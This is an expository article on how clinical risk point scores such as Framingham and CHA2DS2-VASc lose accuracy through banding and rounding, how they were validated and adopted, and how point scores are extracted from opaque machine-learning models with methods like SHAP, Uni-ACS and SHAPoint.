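Banding can also understate risk. On *Framingham CVD risk 2002 (ATPIII)*, a forum page for the medical calculator app MedCalc, a user describes a 34-year-old male smoker with cholesterol of 220, HDL of 35 and a treated blood pressure of 165. His 11 points correspond to a risk of 8%, but the official online calculator, which uses the equation, gave 12%. The men's table gives −9 points for ages 30 to 34 and −4 for ages 35 to 39, so when he turns 35 his score rises to 16 and his estimated risk to more than 20%. That moves him from the lowest risk group to the highest, while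 the equation's estimate rises by about one percentage point.

Rounding the weights is usually less harmful, and its effect has a simple upper limit. Rounding changes each factor's points by at most half a point. With six factors, and 0.25 of the weighted sum to a point, the errors can add up to at most

$$6 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.75$$

The weighted sum is the logarithm of a rate, so an error of 0.75 multiplies the rate by $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. That is enough to raise a 10% risk to 20%.

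An actual table may never reach that limit. In Wilson and colleagues' 1998 equation for men, one point stands for 0.2413 and the age points need no rounding. The rounding error is largest for a diabetic non-smoker with cholesterol of 280 or more, HDL between 50 and 59, and blood pressure in the top category. He gets 1.15 points too many, which overstates his rate by a factor of 1.32. Five-year age bands can introduce an error nearly as large, since men of 55 and 59 get the same age points although the equation gives the older man 1.21 times the rate of the younger.

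These errors are small because the Framingham statisticians rescaled the coefficients before rounding them. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a cruder method, which rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number without rescaling. Any coefficient below 0.5 then becomes zero, so in the 1998 equation for men, diabetes (0.428) and a year of age (0.048) would add no points. A common remedy is to multiply all the coefficients by the same number before rounding, for instance so that the largest becomes 5.

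The lookup table at the end adds some error too. In the ATP III version for men, every total from 0 to 4 stands for 1%, and every total from 16 up stands for "more than 20%". The steps are large near the cut-offs. A man with 11 points has a risk of 8% and a man with 12 has 10%, so one point can move him into a different risk group. Each extra point between 13 and 15 adds four percentage points.

### Errors that cancel on average

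Steinman told UCSF that the differences balance out across the whole group but can matter for individual patients. Random errors would balance out this way. Suppose each of the six rounding errors is equally likely to fall anywhere from half a point too low to half a point too high, independently of the others. The error in the total could then reach 3 points, but its standard deviation would be only 0.7 points, and its average over many patients would be close to zero.

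The errors in a printed table are the same every time it is used. Every man of 45 gets the points of a slightly older man, and everyone who uses the same row gets the same rounding error. Adding more 45-year-olds to the sample doesn't make their error smaller. It cancels out in the average only because men of 49 have the opposite error.

Whether the table more often moves people to a higher or lower risk group than the equation does depends on the sample. Sullivan's slides report a check by the table's developers on about 2,400 people, in which the table and the equation agreed on the risk group for 92%. In 179 of the 194 disagreements, the table put the person in a lower group. (One cell on the slide reads 569, which must be a misprint. A value of 5 reproduces the slide's kappa of 0.87 if a miss by one group counts as half an error. The ordinary kappa would be 0.83.) In Gordon and colleagues'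 sample, two thirds of the moves were to a higher group. It isn't clear why the two samples differ so much, but a correction that fixed one would have made the other worse. Gordon and colleagues also concluded that there was no simple fix, because the pattern of errors varied with risk, sex and age.

### How small can the weights be?

Theoretical computer scientists have asked this question more generally: how large must whole-number weights be to reproduce a given linear threshold function? Such a function takes $n$ yes-or-no facts, adds up the weights of those that are true, and returns "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A points table with a single cut-off is one example.

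Servedio, in *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* (2007), proved that small weights are always enough for a close approximation. For any such function and any error rate $\epsilon$, there is another one with whole-number weights $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ that disagrees with the original on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs and satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 \leq n \cdot 2^{\tilde{O}(1/\epsilon^2)}$$

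For a fixed error rate, no weight has to grow faster than the square root of the number of facts, $n$. Exact reproduction can require far larger weights, and for most linear threshold functions they must grow exponentially with $n$.

Servedio's example is a rule that decides whether one binary number is at least as large as another. If each number has 20 digits, the natural weights are powers of two, up to 524,288. A rule that compares only the first five digits needs no weight above 16. Two random numbers have the same first five digits one time in 32, and if the short rule outputs "yes" for every tie, it is wrong in about half of those cases, which gives an overall error rate of about 1.6%.

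Servedio measures closeness by counting every possible combination of facts equally, as if each patient had each condition with probability one half, independently of the others. But in a population where the first five digits always tied, the short rule would be wrong about half the time.

The proof also shows when rounding is safe. If no small group of facts dominates the sum, Servedio rounds every weight to a multiple of a common unit, much as the Framingham statisticians did. For any chosen margin, the rounded rule can disagree with the original only if the rounding errors add up to at least that margin or the original total lies within that margin of the threshold. With uniformly random inputs, the errors mostly cancel and few totals are that close to the threshold, so both are rare. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) sharpens the bound by replacing $n$ with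 the square of the function's total influence, which is the average number of facts that would each flip the answer if changed alone. Rules whose answers seldom depend on a single fact can therefore use smaller weights.

These results don't guarantee that a short table will be faithful. At an error rate of 10%, the factor $2^{1/\epsilon^2}$ is $2^{100}$. Later bounds are much better, but they still assume uniformly random inputs. Long and Servedio's *On the Weight of Halfspaces over Hamming Balls* studies cases in which only a few of many possible facts are present, which is more like a patient with three diagnoses from a list of hundreds. The weights then don't need to grow with the length of the list, but for some rules they must grow exponentially with a power of $1/\epsilon$ as the approximation gets closer. Long and Servedio attribute the better bounds for uniform inputs to convenient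 properties such as independence between facts. All of these theorems start from yes-or-no facts, so they don't cover banding, which caused the 34-year-old's jump.

### Was the table accurate enough?

The ATP III guidelines acknowledged that the equation was more precise but considered the points accurate enough for clinical purposes. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which published the official calculator, defended the table in a reply that a user posted on the MedCalc page. The institute granted that points can't match the equation perfectly, especially at extreme values. But a patient who gets 12% from one version and 16% from the other is in the same risk group either way and has the same LDL target. That is a fair answer for the 85% of people who stay in their group, but it doesn't help the 34-year-old whose results, 8% and 12%, fall in different groups.

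A better defence of the points table is that the equation itself is imprecise. Gordon and colleagues cite validation studies in which its AUROC was mostly between 0.65 and 0.75. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the limited precision of such equations is one reason their banded model ranked people almost as well as the continuous one. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people. A table that doubled everyone's predicted rate would have the same AUROC as the equation, but it would push many people over a treatment threshold.

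An editorial on Gordon and colleagues' study accepted its main finding. It noted a possible bias, because some of the excluded people on cholesterol drugs may have been prescribed them because of a points score. Those exclusions came to only 11% of the sample, and the editorial doubted that they changed much. It also doubted that the discrepancies had much effect on patients' health, because most doctors used neither version. Still, it said electronic records might make point counting obsolete and called the suggestion to switch to the equation timely.

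The editorial also pointed out that the study did not compare how well the two versions performed. Gordon and colleagues had no data on who later had a heart attack. They argued, plausibly, that a simplified version is very unlikely to beat the original equation, but their data can't show whether the people who changed groups would have been better off with the table or the equation. The 15% still measures the table's fidelity to the equation, since that doesn't require data on heart attacks.

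## How clinical scores were validated and adopted

Testing whether the Framingham equation itself predicts heart attacks is a separate task, which requires data on heart attacks among people whose records weren't used to build the equation. Researchers have run such tests over a hundred times for the Framingham scores and their American successor, and several hundred times for CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc. They found that the scores rank patients by risk moderately well but often misestimate how large the risk is. CHA2DS2-VASc still became widely used in medical practice, partly for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

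### Testing a fixed score on new patients

In an external validation, researchers test a finished score, without altering it, on people from another place or period. They compute each person's score, follow everyone over the time the prediction covers, and record who has the event. They then measure how well the score ranked people by risk, usually with the AUROC, and how closely its predicted risks matched the observed rates.

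The simplest measure of calibration is the number of observed events divided by the number predicted. A ratio of 0.8 means that 80 people had the event for every 100 the score predicted. Researchers may also report a calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that predicted risks are too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people.

If calibration is poor, they can update the score in more or less drastic ways:

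| Update | What the researchers re-estimate | Points | Risk for each total | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The risk of a person with average values | Same | New | Same |
| Common slope | One number that multiplies every coefficient | Same | New | Same |
| Refitting | Every coefficient | New | New | Can change |

Suppose men in a new population develop coronary disease at half the rate that Wilson and colleagues' equation assumes. Halving the baseline rate cuts the predicted risk of their 55-year-old smoker from 33% to 18%, and 11 points on the score sheet would mean a risk of 17% instead of 31%. He still has 11 points, and the ranking of the men doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. Multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor doesn't change the points either, because each point value is a ratio of coefficients and the factor cancels out. Both adjustments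 change only the last column of the table, which gives the risk for each point total.

### Framingham outside Framingham

*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) collected 112 external validations from 38 studies. The validations covered the 1998 Framingham model, the ATP III version and the Pooled Cohort Equations, which replaced Framingham in American guidelines in 2013. On average, all three models overestimated risk. The pooled ratio of observed to predicted events ranged from 0.58, for men under both Framingham models, to 0.79, for women under ATP III. Overestimation was worst in high-risk people and in Europe.

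Some of the overprediction probably reflects better medicine. The models rely at least partly on data from the 1970s, before statins, and treatment has since prevented many of the events they predict. Some of it comes from inconsistent definitions of those events, since half of the validations of the 1998 model did not count angina, which the model was built to predict. Damen and colleagues also rated 84% of the validations that measured calibration as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because the researchers had ignored missing data.

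The errors vary a great deal between populations. I.M. Matters' *Cardiovascular risk calculators may overestimate, study finds* (2015) describes a test on 4,227 Americans aged 50 to 74 from several ethnic groups. Three Framingham scores and the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated events by 37% to 154% in men and by 8% to 67% in women. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* reports that Framingham instead underestimated the risk, by 51% in women and 8% in men, in a group of 2,193 Americans with an average age of 73.5. It also ranked these people barely better than chance, with a c-statistic of about 0.58. These equations rely heavily on age, which does little to distinguish people's risk in a group where nearly everyone is old. An earlier review, cited in *Independent external validation of cardiovascular disease mortality in women*, found populations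 where Framingham predicted 0.43 times the observed risk and others where it predicted 2.87 times.

Updating the baseline or the slope usually corrects most of the miscalibration. Among validations that tried this, Damen and colleagues found large improvements in calibration, and refitting the whole model added little. The c-statistic hardly changed with either method. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, by between 68% and 125%, depending on sex and race. Recalibration brought the predictions closer to the observed rates in every group except white women and left the c-statistics unchanged.

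### Refitting the equations in Austria

In *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations*, Wallisch, Heinze and colleagues (2020) used data from the free yearly health check that Austria offers its residents. The data covered 1,684,012 people aged 30 to 79 with no recorded cardiovascular disease. They refitted two Framingham equations and the Pooled Cohort Equations on two thirds of these people and tested the refitted equations on the remaining third. They predicted five-year risk and sorted people into seven risk categories.

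| Equation | C-statistic, women | C-statistic, men | Same category | Moved up | Moved down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framingham 1991 | 0.769 → 0.784 | 0.755 → 0.770 | 61.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| Framingham 2008 | 0.768 → 0.787 | 0.759 → 0.773 | 49.0% | 7.6% | 43.4% |
| Pooled Cohort | 0.776 → 0.782 | 0.715 → 0.725 | 35.5% | 64.1% | 0.4% |

The original Framingham equations overestimated the average risk, although they underestimated it in people over 65. The Pooled Cohort Equations underestimated it at all ages, whereas in America they usually overestimate it. Part of this underestimation may be an artefact of using hospital codes that were too broad, because Wallisch and colleagues counted more events for the Pooled Cohort Equations (60,219) than for Framingham (about 55,000), even though the Pooled Cohort Equations predict a narrower set of events.

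Refitting raised no c-statistic by more than 0.02, but it moved between 38.5% and 64.5% of people to a different risk category. Most of these moves seem to have been corrections. The original 2008 equation gave 101,442 people a five-year risk between 1.25% and 2.49%. The refitted version moved 60,326 of them to a lower category, and the observed risk in that group was 1.04%. It moved 221 up by three categories, and their observed risk was about 12%.

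Two models can be about equally accurate and still classify many people differently. Wallisch and colleagues refitted two Framingham equations to the same registry to predict the same outcome. The c-statistics of the refitted equations differ by only 0.003 in each sex, but the equations put 16.9% of people in different risk categories.

### CHA2DS2-VASc in national registries

Lip and colleagues had only 25 events when they introduced CHA2DS2-VASc. Danish registries, which link hospital admissions to prescriptions, allowed a much larger test. In *Validation of risk stratification schemes for predicting stroke and thromboembolism*, Olesen, Lip and colleagues (2011) followed 73,538 patients who left hospital with atrial fibrillation between 1997 and 2006 and were not taking anticoagulants. In the first year, patients who scored 0 on CHA2DS2-VASc had 0.78 strokes or other clots per 100 person-years,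 compared with 1.67 for patients who scored 0 on CHADS2. The newer score was therefore better at identifying people who could safely go without treatment.

Groups of patients with the same total can still have very different rates. Patients with 1 point had a rate of 2.01 overall, but 2.88 if the point was for being 65 to 74 and 3.47 if it was for diabetes (with a wide confidence interval of 1.65 to 7.27).

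Olesen and colleagues also report c-statistics between 0.850 and 0.888 for the three CHA2DS2-VASc risk classes, but these can't be AUROCs in the usual sense. The score put about 80% of the patients in the high-risk class. Even if every stroke had happened in that class, most pairs of a patient with a stroke and a patient without one would have been ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC could not have been much above 0.6. A method that leaves out ties could produce a much higher number. When Olesen and colleagues used the full point totals instead of classes, CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc performed about equally well.

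Crawford's *Estimating Stroke and Bleeding Risk in Atrial Fibrillation* summarises more typical results from a Swedish cohort of 182,678 patients. Among the 90,490 who never took anticoagulants, the c-statistic was 0.67 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.66 for CHADS2. These patients may have been at lower risk than average, since doctors had some reason not to treat them.

CHA2DS2-VASc discriminates only modestly. *Comprehensive comparison of stroke risk score performance* (2022) pooled results from 6.3 million patients and found c-statistics of 0.644 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.658 for CHADS2. The c-statistic for CHADS2 was much higher in its first test, at 0.81, according to *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*.

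Calibration has had less attention. The 2022 review covers 329 validations but found calibration results in only 17 studies. *Predictive performance of the CHA2DS2‐VASc rule in atrial fibrillation* (Doorn, Debray and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 validations and found that stroke risks for the same total varied widely. At a total of 1, Crawford gives a Swedish rate of 0.6 strokes per 100 years at risk, less than a third of the Danish figure. The Danish figure also includes clots elsewhere in the body, but clots in the lungs made up only 7.7% of the events.

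This matters most near the treatment threshold. MDedge's *CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 linked to lower stroke risk than previously reported* describes another Swedish analysis, which put the risk for patients with a total of 1 at 0.1% to 0.2% for women and 0.5% to 0.7% for men, depending on the definition of stroke. The researchers would not expect anticoagulants to help at that level of risk. They might well help at the Danish rate, so doctors who agree on a patient's total can still have good reasons to disagree about prescribing them.

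Better weights help a little. In *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 20,517 patients to build a ten-item score with a maximum of 23 points. When applied without adjustment to 8,309 patients from other registries, it had a c-statistic of 0.652, compared with 0.612 for CHA2DS2-VASc. In the original sample, its c-statistic of 0.661 was not significantly different from those of two machine learning models that used the same ten facts (0.659 and 0.667). So the choice of facts, rather than the use of simple addition, seems to limit accuracy. A model that also used electrocardiograms might do better, but Xie and colleagues didn't test one.

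### Why doctors use CHA2DS2-VASc

CHA2DS2-VASc has a c-statistic of about 0.65, so superior prediction can't explain its popularity. One advantage is that the total leads directly to a decision. *Stroke in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* gives the usual rule, under which men with 0 points and women with 1 need no treatment, and doctors should consider anticoagulants for anyone with more. The name also makes the score easy to memorise. Its letters stand for the rows of the points table, and a subscript 2 marks each row worth two points, so anyone who remembers the name and what its letters stand for knows the whole table.

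Guidelines made CHA2DS2-VASc standard, and *Usage Patterns of Web-Based Stroke Calculators in Clinical Decision Support* (Kummer, Shakir and colleagues, 2021) lists endorsements from European, American, British and Asia-Pacific bodies between 2012 and 2017. The researchers, some of whom were employed by MDCalc's publisher, also counted page views on that site. From 2016 to 2018, CHA2DS2-VASc was the second most viewed of the site's 454 calculators, with 5.5% of all page views and 32% of those for the 48 stroke-related calculators. CHADS2 fell from 7th in 2011–2015 to 22nd, although its calculator had been online two years longer.

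Kummer and colleagues suggest that guidelines partly explain the calculator's page views, along with how common atrial fibrillation is and doctors' familiarity with CHADS2. Page views don't show how much each factor contributed or what doctors did with the result. They do show that many people look up a calculator to add eight small numbers, so even a score designed for mental arithmetic is often calculated with software.

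The Framingham scores had official backing too, but doctors were slower to take them up. According to the editorial on Gordon and colleagues' study, most doctors used neither the table nor the equation, and most didn't change their decisions even with a risk score attached to the patient's chart.

Doctors do need help estimating cardiovascular risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Multivariable Risk Models* describes a study in which 79 hospital physicians estimated this risk in 12 written cases, and only 24% of their estimates were accurate. But the ATP III table requires blood tests and finding the right column, while CHA2DS2-VASc requires a medical history and adding up points. That difference probably explains some of the gap in use, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

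### Do patients do better when doctors use a score?

An accurate score won't help patients if doctors ignore it or would have made the same decisions without it. The best evidence on whether scores help comes from trials that randomly assign doctors or patients to use a score or not. A 2017 Cochrane review by Karmali and colleagues covered 41 such trials of cardiovascular risk scores, with 194,035 participants. Only three trials contributed to its main result on cardiovascular events, which occurred in 5.4% of people in the score groups and 5.3% of people receiving usual care. Doctors with scores prescribed more preventive drugs, and their patients' cholesterol and blood pressure fell slightly. Many of the trials were short, so they may have missed a small benefit.

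The American College of Cardiology similarly reports intermediate results of more treatment in line with guidelines, modest improvements and no harm. It adds that telling patients their risk once is ineffective, but repeated information and counselling slightly reduce predicted risk.

The evidence for CHA2DS2-VASc is more indirect. Trials have shown that anticoagulants prevent strokes, and registries have shown that strokes become more common as the total rises. Together, these findings reasonably suggest that patients with high totals should get the drugs, but they don't amount to a trial of the score itself. Crawford thought it unlikely that anyone would ever run one.

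### From points tables to software

Guidelines for preventing heart disease have largely stopped using point scores. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends QRISK3, an equation fitted to general practice records. Besides the traditional risk factors, it uses ethnicity, kidney disease, family history and how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. The doctor's software can fill in many of these from the patient's record. The institute's usual threshold for offering a statin is a ten-year risk of 10%.

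The European Society of Cardiology's 2025 update to its cholesterol guidelines uses SCORE2, together with a version for people aged 70 and over. SCORE2 is designed to be recalibrated locally, and its developers calibrated it separately for four groups of European countries. It still comes as printed charts, but users look up a coloured cell by age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol instead of adding up points.

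In the United States, the 2025 blood pressure guideline used the PREVENT equations, and the 2026 cholesterol guideline adopts them in place of the Pooled Cohort Equations (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). White (2026), in *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, describes the new recommendations as centred on the PREVENT app. However, Carter (2026), in *Hyperlipidemia*, a review for family doctors published in November, recommends both PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations.

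PREVENT ranks people by risk about as well as its predecessor but is better calibrated. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, it is considerably more accurate in all demographic groups, and its risk estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower. The guideline writers therefore lowered the treatment thresholds. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) says that doctors should now start to consider treatment at a ten-year risk of 3%, which it equates roughly with 7.5% on the old equations. If estimates are 40% to 50% lower, however, 3% corresponds to an old estimate of 5% to 6%, so the new threshold includes people at lower risk than that comparison suggests. The risk bands also determine LDL targets, which the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) gives as below 70 for people at 10% or more and below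 100 for those between 3% and 10%.

None of these calculators is an opaque model, because their developers have published the equations and anyone can check an output with a spreadsheet. They lack only a pen-and-paper version, which matters less when the original equations are public. CHA2DS2-VASc without its point for sex is still a sum, and *Compliance to direct oral anticoagulation therapy and clinical outcomes after catheter ablation* groups its patients by totals of 0, 1 and 2 or more to match current European guidelines.

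### Why a surrogate can't borrow this record

Wilson and colleagues needed 12 years of follow-up to fit their equations, and other researchers then spent two decades testing them elsewhere. An overseer who can query the opaque model can test a surrogate far more quickly, by running 10,000 past patients through both and measuring fidelity the same day. This test doesn't require waiting for strokes to occur or deciding whether angina counts as an outcome.

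However, a point table's close match to one version of a model is not evidence that either the table or the model predicts strokes. The 329 validations in the 2022 review tested a particular set of points against patient outcomes, so they would not support a surrogate that listed the same eight facts as CHA2DS2-VASc but assigned them different points.

Validation of a surrogate can also go out of date faster than validation of a clinical score, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while populations change slowly. Damen and colleagues could not confirm statistically that overestimation had grown over the years, although they expected it to. The switch from the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT shows how much a replacement can matter. For a patient whose risk was 7.5% under the old equations, PREVENT would typically give about 4%. A points table that reproduced the old equations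 perfectly would therefore give nearly twice the new estimate on the day of the switch, with no change in the patient. The table might still rank people much as PREVENT does, in which case a new risk column would correct most of the error.

Sometimes a new column isn't enough. If a developer replaced one of the refitted Austrian equations with the other, accuracy and average risk would barely change, but 16.9% of people would land in a different category. A points table that had matched the old equation perfectly would now give all of them the wrong category. The developer could truthfully announce that performance was unaffected, and an overseer who relied on that announcement would keep using a table that no longer described the model. A surrogate's points table therefore needs to show the model's version number and be retested for fidelity whenever that number changes. If the developer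 doesn't announce updates, the overseer has to keep resubmitting the same test patients and check whether the answers change.

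## Extracting a point score from a trained model

To build a surrogate, a developer needs enough access to the opaque model to run it on patient data and record its outputs, but doesn't need access to its internals.

### Query the model and fit its answers

The general method is to train a simple model on the opaque model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations of classifiers, does this in a few lines of code. The code trains a neural network, uses it to classify every training case, and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to the predicted classes.

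In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. When too few real cases reach a branch to choose the next split reliably, Trepan generates more and labels them with the network. Osbert Bastani and colleagues did something similar in 2017, drawing new inputs from a probability distribution fitted to the real ones. Generated cases help only if they resemble the patients the overseer cares about.

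Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how closely a surrogate can follow clinical models. They used data from the International Stroke Trial to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient, and made 24 copies, each with a planted flaw. An analyst then fitted a 42-term equation to each model's log-odds, which for a risk $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its terms. On 7,686 later patients, the equations reproduced on average 95.9% of the variation in the models' log-odds. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that chose its own queries, reached 97.6%, but its equations had a median of 128 terms.

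Neural networks were the hardest to copy, although Liu and Yang had expected more trouble with models made of decision trees. The analyst's equations for the networks were off by an average of 0.302 in log-odds, which is enough to turn a risk of 20% into 25%. Access to the networks' weights hardly helped. For the two unaltered networks, the language model reproduced 95.1% of the variation with access and 94.7% without it.

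These are equations with decimal coefficients, and even the shorter ones have five times as many terms as CHA2DS2-VASc has rows. A points table would have to be much shorter, and banding the inputs and rounding the coefficients would lose more information.

The opaque model can also be a language model. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fitted surrogates to cardiovascular risk estimates from three older language models and applied them to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank study. The average ten-year risk was 13.7% with the surrogate for GPT-4 and 7.9% with the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro, while 6.4% of the people had an event. The language models gave inconsistent answers when asked directly, but each surrogate always gives the same answer for the same patient. This consistency is convenient for users but limits fidelity, since no fixed table can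 match a model whose answers for the same patient vary.

### SHAP values

Most clinical papers that turn a model into a point score first use SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, to break each of the model's outputs into contributions from each input. They then build the points from those contributions rather than fitting the points to the outputs.

A SHAP value is one feature's share of one prediction. Suppose a model's output averages 2.0 over all patients and is 3.1 for one of them. SHAP might credit 0.7 of the difference to her age and 0.6 to a blood test, and subtract 0.2 for her blood pressure. To find the shares, it starts from the average output, reveals the patient's facts to the model one at a time, and records how much each fact changes the output. The size of a change can depend on which facts the model already has, so SHAP averages over every possible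 order. The shares always add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for patient $x$, $\phi_0$ is the average output and $\phi_j(x)$ is the share of feature $j$.

This sum has one term per feature, as a points table does, but $\phi_j(x)$ depends on all of the patient's features. Two 75-year-olds who differ in other ways can therefore have different age terms, whereas a points table must give them the same age points.

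### Uni-ACS, step by step

Li, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Auto Clinical Scoring (Uni-ACS) with Interpretable ML models*, convert SHAP values into points as follows:

1. Train the model and compute the SHAP values of every feature for many patients.
2. Keep the features with the largest SHAP values overall. In the experiments this meant ten.
3. For each feature, plot SHAP value against feature value, draw a smooth curve through the dots, and cut the feature into bands wherever the curve crosses zero.
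4. Average the SHAP values within each band.
5. Divide every average by the smallest one, ignoring signs, and round to the nearest whole number. Then add a constant to get rid of negative points.
6. Calibrate the model's probabilities if necessary, and use them to work out a risk for each total.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the exact sum with an approximate one,

$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_j \sum_k \hat\phi_{jk}\, c_{jk}$$

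where $\hat\phi_{jk}$ is the average SHAP value in band $k$ of feature $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is 1 if the patient falls in that band and 0 otherwise. Step 5 then gives

$$\text{points}_{jk} = \text{round}\left(\frac{\hat\phi_{jk}}{\min|\hat\phi|}\right)$$

If patients aged 75 and over have an average SHAP value of 0.30 for age, and the smallest average in the table is 0.06, being 75 or over is worth 0.30/0.06 = 5 points. The smallest average plays the same role as the constant $B$ in the Framingham recipe, and a very small one inflates the points. If it were 0.01, the same age band would be worth 30 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also warn that a curve that follows the dots too closely may cross zero many times and produce far too many bands.

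Cutting a feature's curve at zero separates the values that raise the model's output from those that lower it. A curve that only rises crosses zero once, so a measurement such as age is split into two bands and becomes a single yes-or-no question. This keeps the table short, but it is much coarser than Framingham's five-year age bands.

### What the conversion cost

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of sepsis patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One set covers 4,555 patients treated between 2001 and 2012, of whom 1,735 died within 28 days. The other covers 7,690 patients treated between 2008 and 2019, of whom 535 died within 28 days and 2,067 went to intensive care within two days. They trained four kinds of model. Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the AUROC of each model and then that of its score,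 on patients held out from training:

| Source model | Death, 2001–2012 | Death, 2008–2019 | Intensive care, 2008–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting | 0.866 → 0.745 | 0.899 → 0.867 | 0.910 → 0.880 |
| Random forest | 0.851 → 0.750 | 0.900 → 0.862 | 0.902 → 0.880 |
| Logistic regression | 0.816 → 0.694 | 0.878 → 0.821 | 0.898 → 0.857 |
| Neural network | 0.787 → 0.590 | 0.803 → 0.612 | 0.799 → 0.601 |

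Li and colleagues report that the tree ensembles lost between 2.4% and 13.9% of their original AUROC, and the neural networks between 23.8% and 25.0%. These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. Of their original AUROC above 0.5, the tree ensembles lost between 5% and 33%, and the neural networks between 63% and 69%.

The scores from tree ensembles still predicted better than scores made in the classical way from a logistic regression, which had AUROCs of 0.670, 0.785 and 0.846. They also beat a score that a program had optimised directly on patient outcomes, though that score could use only five facts instead of ten.

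Li and colleagues attribute the neural-network result to having too little data for SHAP. SHAP values can be computed quickly for tree models, but they used Kernel SHAP for the networks, which is slow, so they cut the number of patients to save computing time. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by also cutting the number of patients for a tree model. The network's finished table does look wrong, because it adds a point for high blood fats, a diagnosis recorded in 4.9% of the survivors and only 2.5% of the patients who died. Either the network had learned something odd or the SHAP estimates were too noisy to describe it. Both problems could lower the AUROC, so the fall doesn't show which one occurred.

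The logistic regression row helps show where the loss comes from. A logistic regression adds up its features and has no interactions unless someone adds them, so a points table can in principle follow it closely. Yet on the older records its loss from conversion was 15.0%, slightly more than either tree ensemble's. Most of that loss must come from dropping features, banding and rounding. Li and colleagues settled on ten features because a model needed that many to reach an AUROC of 0.8, so coarse bands probably account for much of the remaining fall to about 0.7.

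To show that a score is consistent with its source model, they plot the score's contribution for each of the ten features over the model's SHAP values, and call the match "empirical proof of consistency". The plots show that the table gives points for roughly the right ranges, but not whether the score and the model agree about any particular patient. The AUROCs imply that they often disagree. The gradient boosting model for the older records correctly ranks 86.6% of the pairs made up of a patient who died and one who survived. The score correctly ranks 74.5%, so the two must treat at least 12% of those pairs differently.

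### Why averaging removes interactions

Suppose a model's output depends on two yes-or-no facts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and is simply their product. It is 1 for patients who have both facts and 0 for everyone else, which is a pure interaction. Let a share $p_1$ of patients have the first fact and $p_2$ the second, independently. The SHAP value of the first fact then works out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - p_1)(x_2 + p_2)$$

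The formula contains $x_2$, so patients with the same value of the first feature get different SHAP values for that feature. On a plot of SHAP values, the interaction appears as vertical scatter among patients with the same feature value.

Averaging over everyone with the same $x_1$ replaces $x_2$ with its average, $p_2$, and leaves $(x_1 - p_1)p_2$. Doing the same for the second fact and adding the average output, $p_1p_2$, gives a score of $x_1p_2 + x_2p_1 - p_1p_2$. The difference between the model and this score is

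$$(x_1 - p_1)(x_2 - p_2)$$

A point score adds up separate contributions, so it cannot reproduce the part of the model that depends on combinations of findings. That part averages zero over all patients, so the score still gets the average risk right. It is largest for patients who have two rare findings together. Because there are few such patients, a score can be badly wrong about them and still have nearly the same AUROC as the model.

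### SHAPoint and NEAR

*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) chooses the bands differently. It adds random numbers as fake features, trains a gradient boosting model, ranks the features by average SHAP value, and keeps those ranked above the first fake one. For each feature kept, it fits a small decision tree that predicts the SHAP value from that feature's value alone, and each leaf of the tree becomes a band. The lowest band of each feature gets 0 points, and the other bands are scaled so that the highest score in the table equals a chosen maximum.

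Their example uses 70,000 public records with 11 features, labelled by whether the person has cardiovascular disease. This is the table:

| Feature | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0 up to 118.5; 2 up to 129.5; 5 up to 134.5; 10 above |
| Age | 0 up to 42.5; 3 up to 54.4; 4 up to 60.8; 6 above |
| Cholesterol | 0 if normal; 1 if above normal; 4 if well above normal |

A 58-year-old with a blood pressure of 132 and normal cholesterol scores 9 out of 20. The bands are finer than Uni-ACS's, but a rise in blood pressure from 134 to 135 still adds 5 points. Although the table uses only three of the 11 features, the score's AUROC was about 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the gradient boosting model.

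A logistic regression did almost as well on these records, with 0.782 for three features. On intensive care records it had a higher AUROC than SHAPoint (0.868 against 0.845 with ten features), but SHAPoint did much better on a measure that gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who have the event. So it isn't obvious that extracting a score from an opaque model gives a better predictor.

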